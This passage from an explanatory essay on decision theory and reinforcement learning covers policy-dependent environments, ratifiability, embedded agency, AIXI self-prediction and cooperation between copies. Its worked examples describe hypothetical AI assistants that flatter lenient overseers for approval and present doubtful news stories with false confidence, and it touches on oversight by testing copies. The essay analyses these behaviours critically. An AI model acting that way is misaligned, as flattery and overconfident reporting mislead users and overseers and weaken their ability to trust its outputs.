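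The robot did better because it changed what people were trying to do. This was harmless because one bottle was the better choice and the robot had reliable information about which one. A news assistant has no such information about which stories a user should care about, and the same model would help it find the users who are easiest to influence.

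## What if the world responds to a system's policy and not only to its actions?

In a Markov decision process, the environment responds only to a system's actions, not to its policy, the rule it uses to choose them. If two systems take the same action in the same state, they face the same possible results with the same probabilities, even if they would act differently in other states. People often break this assumption by learning a system's habits, testing copies of it, reading its code or retraining it. A game-theoretic model can represent these people if they pursue their goals rationally, but many don't.

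### An agent outside its world

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, relies on the same assumption. AIXI starts with every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to shorter programs. It rules out environments that conflict with its observations, then picks the action with the highest expected reward across the rest. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who only watches the screen and presses buttons. The game can't detect what the player is thinking or change how the player decides.

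A self-driving car is in a different position, as Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. Suppose a developer tests careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving looks better. The developer then releases thousands of careful cars. Drivers learn that these cars always give way and start cutting them off, which makes trips much longer and removes some of the safety benefit. The test correctly measured the effect of driving carefully for a day, but it didn't measure how other drivers would respond to a policy of always driving carefully.

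### A case with payoffs

Bell and colleagues model such situations by letting rewards and transitions depend on the policy as well as on the state and action. Their simplest example is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. A predictor who knows the agent's policy, but not what it will do on this occasion, first decides whether to put 10 in an opaque box. The agent then takes either that box alone or both that box and a transparent one that contains 5.

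Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's policy takes only the opaque box. The predictor fills that box with probability $p$, so the average payoffs are

$$\text{one box: } 10p, \qquad \text{both boxes: } 10p + 5,$$
$$\text{whole policy: } p(10p) + (1-p)(10p+5) = 5 + 5p.$$

| Probability of taking one box | One box pays | Both boxes pay | The policy averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
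| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

In every row, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one. But the best policy is to always take one box, because the agent's policy determines how often the opaque box is full. In the car example, giving way corresponds to taking both boxes. It is the better choice on each occasion, but it encourages other drivers to cut in.

### What a learner converges to

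A value-based learner estimates how much reward each action brings in each state and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. If it starts by taking one box half the time, taking one box yields 5 on average and taking both yields 10, so it takes both more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often and both averages fall, but the gap between them stays at 5. The learner ends up always taking both boxes and getting 5, half of what it could have had.

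A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available, given that the agent is following that policy. Always taking both boxes is ratifiable, because the opaque box is then empty and taking it alone would yield nothing. Always taking only the opaque box is not, because that box is then full and taking both would yield 15. Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can only settle on a ratifiable policy. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it eventually almost always picks the action with the highest estimate.

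The result also depends on exploration, because a learner that stops trying some actions may never correct its estimates for them. The theorem then requires only that the actions the policy still takes are equally good, so a learner that stopped taking both boxes early could keep the better policy. That would be luck, because the same lack of exploration could also lock it into a bad policy.

Bell and colleagues also show that a learner may never settle on a policy. They prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In a puzzle called Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between two cities, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city half the time. A common type of learner picks the option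 it currently rates highest, except when it occasionally experiments. It can never settle on this policy because it never gives the two cities equal probability.

Other learners adjust their probabilities gradually and often find the right mixture. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which these learners almost surely never settle, because they move away from the only ratifiable policy whenever they get close to it. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors with a heavy penalty for losing, learners kept switching between moves in longer and longer cycles. A developer who saw such cycles in a deployed assistant might attribute them to changes in its users when the assistant's own learning was the cause.

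Bell and colleagues studied only simple learners, and they expect most real situations to depend only partly on the policy. A learner could estimate the value of whole policies instead of the value of each action in each state, but there are far more policies to compare. With ten states and three actions, there are 30 action values but 59,049 deterministic policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements an agent that evaluates policies more directly, but only for problems with a single state.

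### Stable policies over many steps

In performative prediction, forecasts change the data they predict. Performative reinforcement learning extends this to systems that act over many steps. A stable policy is the best one for the environment it produces, which is essentially what ratifiability requires. In the example above, taking both boxes is stable, but taking one is optimal. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that previous methods based on repeated retraining aimed only for stable policies, and develops a method that aims for the optimal policy.

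Even stability is harder to achieve than in prediction, where Farina and Perdomo showed that some mixture of models is always stable. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two tests of stability for a mixture of policies. The local test checks whether better actions exist in the situations that the deployed policies reach, weighted by how often they reach them. The global test compares the mixture with every other policy, including those that may lead to quite different situations. An algorithm can always find a mixture that comes as close as desired to passing the local test, but Mandal gives an example in which every mixture fails the global one. A developer who looks for improvements only in an assistant's usual conversations could therefore miss a much better policy that leads to different conversations.

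### An agent inside its world

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant ask how to theorize about an agent that is part of its environment. Such an agent is smaller than its world, so it can't store a complete model of that world. The world may also contain copies of the agent, or people who predict its behavior and respond to those predictions as well as to its past actions. Because the agent's decision is itself a fact about the world, it is unclear how the agent can compare actions when it will take only one of them.

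If the agent knows that it will take action $A$, the probability of any other action $B$ is zero, and the usual formula for the chance of a good result given $B$ becomes $0/0$. Demski and Garrabrant show that the problem can also lead to bad choices. Suppose an agent can take \$5 or \$10, and takes the \$5 if it can prove the statement "If I take the \$5, I get \$5, and if I take the \$10, I get nothing." Otherwise, it takes the \$10.

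A proof of this statement would make it true. The agent would take the \$5 and get \$5, and the claim about the \$10 would hold because in logic a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. By Löb's theorem, a statement is provable whenever one can prove that its provability would make it true. With enough time to think, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the \$5, so giving it more time doesn't correct the mistake.

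### Teaching AIXI to predict itself

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions and observations together, as one sequence produced by one program. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI and show that it can fail to learn even a trivial environment. In their example, each observation repeats the action just before it. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never become reliably correct, while AIXI's usual method of prediction learns the pattern.

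No program could generate these sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter allow an adversary to choose them. They do this because AIXI's behaviour is uncomputable, so none of the programs that joint AIXI considers accurately describes joint AIXI. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose a sequence that defeats its own predictions. Wyeth and Hutter also show that the failure disappears in deterministic environments if the probabilities of the possible next symbols are rescaled to add up to 1. Whether rescaling also works in environments with chance is an open question.

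In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) address the underlying problem by widening the set of possibilities the agent considers. Each possibility is a "universe", a rule that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent updates its beliefs about which universe it is in after its own actions as well as its observations.

The main results rest on two assumptions. The agent must give some positive probability to the true universe, which includes the agent itself. This assumption is called a grain of truth. The agent must also never rule out any sequence of actions and observations, which avoids the $0/0$ problem. Under these assumptions, the agent's predictions provably converge to the truth, even if the world contains other agents that are learning about it. In repeated games, such agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium,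 in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them.

### Cooperation between copies

These equilibria allow cooperation that standard game theory rules out. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two ordinary rational players defect. But if the players are exact copies and know it, they will make the same choice, and each gets more if they both cooperate.

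Meulemans and colleagues analyse two identical agents that don't know they are identical and care only about the current round. Each gives probability $\alpha$ to the other being a copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same set of policies. With the payoffs above, cooperating is better in expectation once an agent thinks a copy is more likely than not. If $\alpha = 0.2$, both defect at first. Each matching move is evidence that they are copies, and they switch to cooperation once

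$$0.2 > 0.8\,m_k,$$

where $m_k$ is the probability that a policy drawn from the set would have defected in all $k$ rounds so far. They therefore switch when $m_k$ falls below 0.25. But if 10% of the policies, by weight, would go on defecting forever, agents with an $\alpha$ below about 0.09 never switch. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the agents' initial beliefs alone determine which one they reach.

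Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high $\alpha$ because a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two different programs. This argument is reasonable for AI systems built from the same model, but much weaker for an assistant and its human overseer, who are not copies and may make decisions in very different ways.

### Is an agent's own action evidence?

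Self-prediction is contested because it leads an agent to treat its own choice as evidence about the world. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that the agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Causal decision theory judges an action only by its effects, so it recommends defecting in a prisoner's dilemma even against a copy of the agent.

Suppose an assistant is equally likely to have lenient or strict overseers, and training has taught it to flatter lenient overseers 90% of the time and strict ones 10% of the time. Lenient overseers approve of 90% of flattering replies and 80% of blunt ones, while strict overseers approve of 20% of flattering replies and 60% of blunt ones.

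| Reply | Expected approval, with the action as evidence | Expected approval, counting only its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 83% | 55% |
| Blunt | 62% | 70% |

In the first column, the assistant reasons that if it flatters, its overseers are probably lenient. A causal decision theorist would object that flattery doesn't make strict overseers lenient, and that blunt replies do better when the probability of either kind of overseer is held at one half. Meulemans and colleagues reply to such objections that an embedded agent's choice is part of the world's normal course, not an intervention from outside, so ignoring the evidence it provides makes predictions worse. Their reply is persuasive when an agent is dealing with exact copies of itself, but here the evidence helps an observer predict the overseers and is a poor guide to what the assistant should do.

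The assistant would soon learn from its ratings which overseers it had, but experience can't correct every such mistake. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy, some initial beliefs make that policy look best. For example, an agent may believe that departing from its usual behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a terrible world. It then never does so, and never finds out that it was wrong. More exploration could correct the belief, but random exploration may be unsafe.

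### Overseers who respond to the policy

This matters to a model of oversight mainly because an overseer can respond to what a system would do, even if it hasn't done it. For example, a developer may test a copy of an assistant in a thousand invented conversations and release the assistant only if the copy behaves well. The assistant's later environment then depends on how it would behave in situations that its users may never create. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, proposes environments that simulate the agent and respond to its hypothetical behaviour.

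The news assistant's user also responds to a policy, because she learns how far to trust confident and hedged summaries. Presenting one doubtful story confidently raises its chance of approval from 50% to 90%, so a value-based learner does this more and more often. Once every summary sounds confident, her approval rate is back at 70%, and she can no longer tell which summaries to doubt.

Suppose the developer now adds a penalty worth 5 percentage points of approval for presenting a doubtful story confidently. Confidence still raises a summary's approval by at least 20 points, so the value-based learner keeps presenting doubtful stories confidently. A learner that compared whole policies, and allowed the user time to adapt, would measure no extra approval from overconfidence, only the penalty, so it would hedge the doubtful stories.

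*Approval-Directed Agency and the Decision Theory of Newcomb-like Problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) shows that if an overseer scores actions by their expected value, the overseer's decision theory matters as well as the agent's. In Newcomb's problem, an overseer who treats the contents of the boxes as fixed would score taking both boxes 5 points higher than taking only one. A system trained on those scores could learn to take both, even if it could work out that a policy of taking only one earned more.

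Nobody can run the full theory of self-prediction. To give agents a grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues use an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can, including questions about the predictions of agents that use it. This settles the regress in which each agent predicts the other's predictions, but only because all the agents consult the same oracle, and an assistant and a human overseer have no such device to share. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a related oracle that is limit computable, meaning that a program can approach its answers over time. Stopping the program at any point gives a preliminary answer, but it may not be possible to tell how accurate that answer is.

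A practical system has to learn an approximate model instead. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trains a model to predict actions, observations and rewards in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, starting with 200,000 games between random players. Its agent then chooses each move by simulating the next 15 rounds. This two-move game is far simpler than a year of conversations with an overseer. Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations to usually lack a grain of truth, and it is unknown how much of the theory's guarantee holds without one. They also leave open how an agent could safely change its own algorithm or goals, so the theory offers little guidance on a system that helps to retrain itself.
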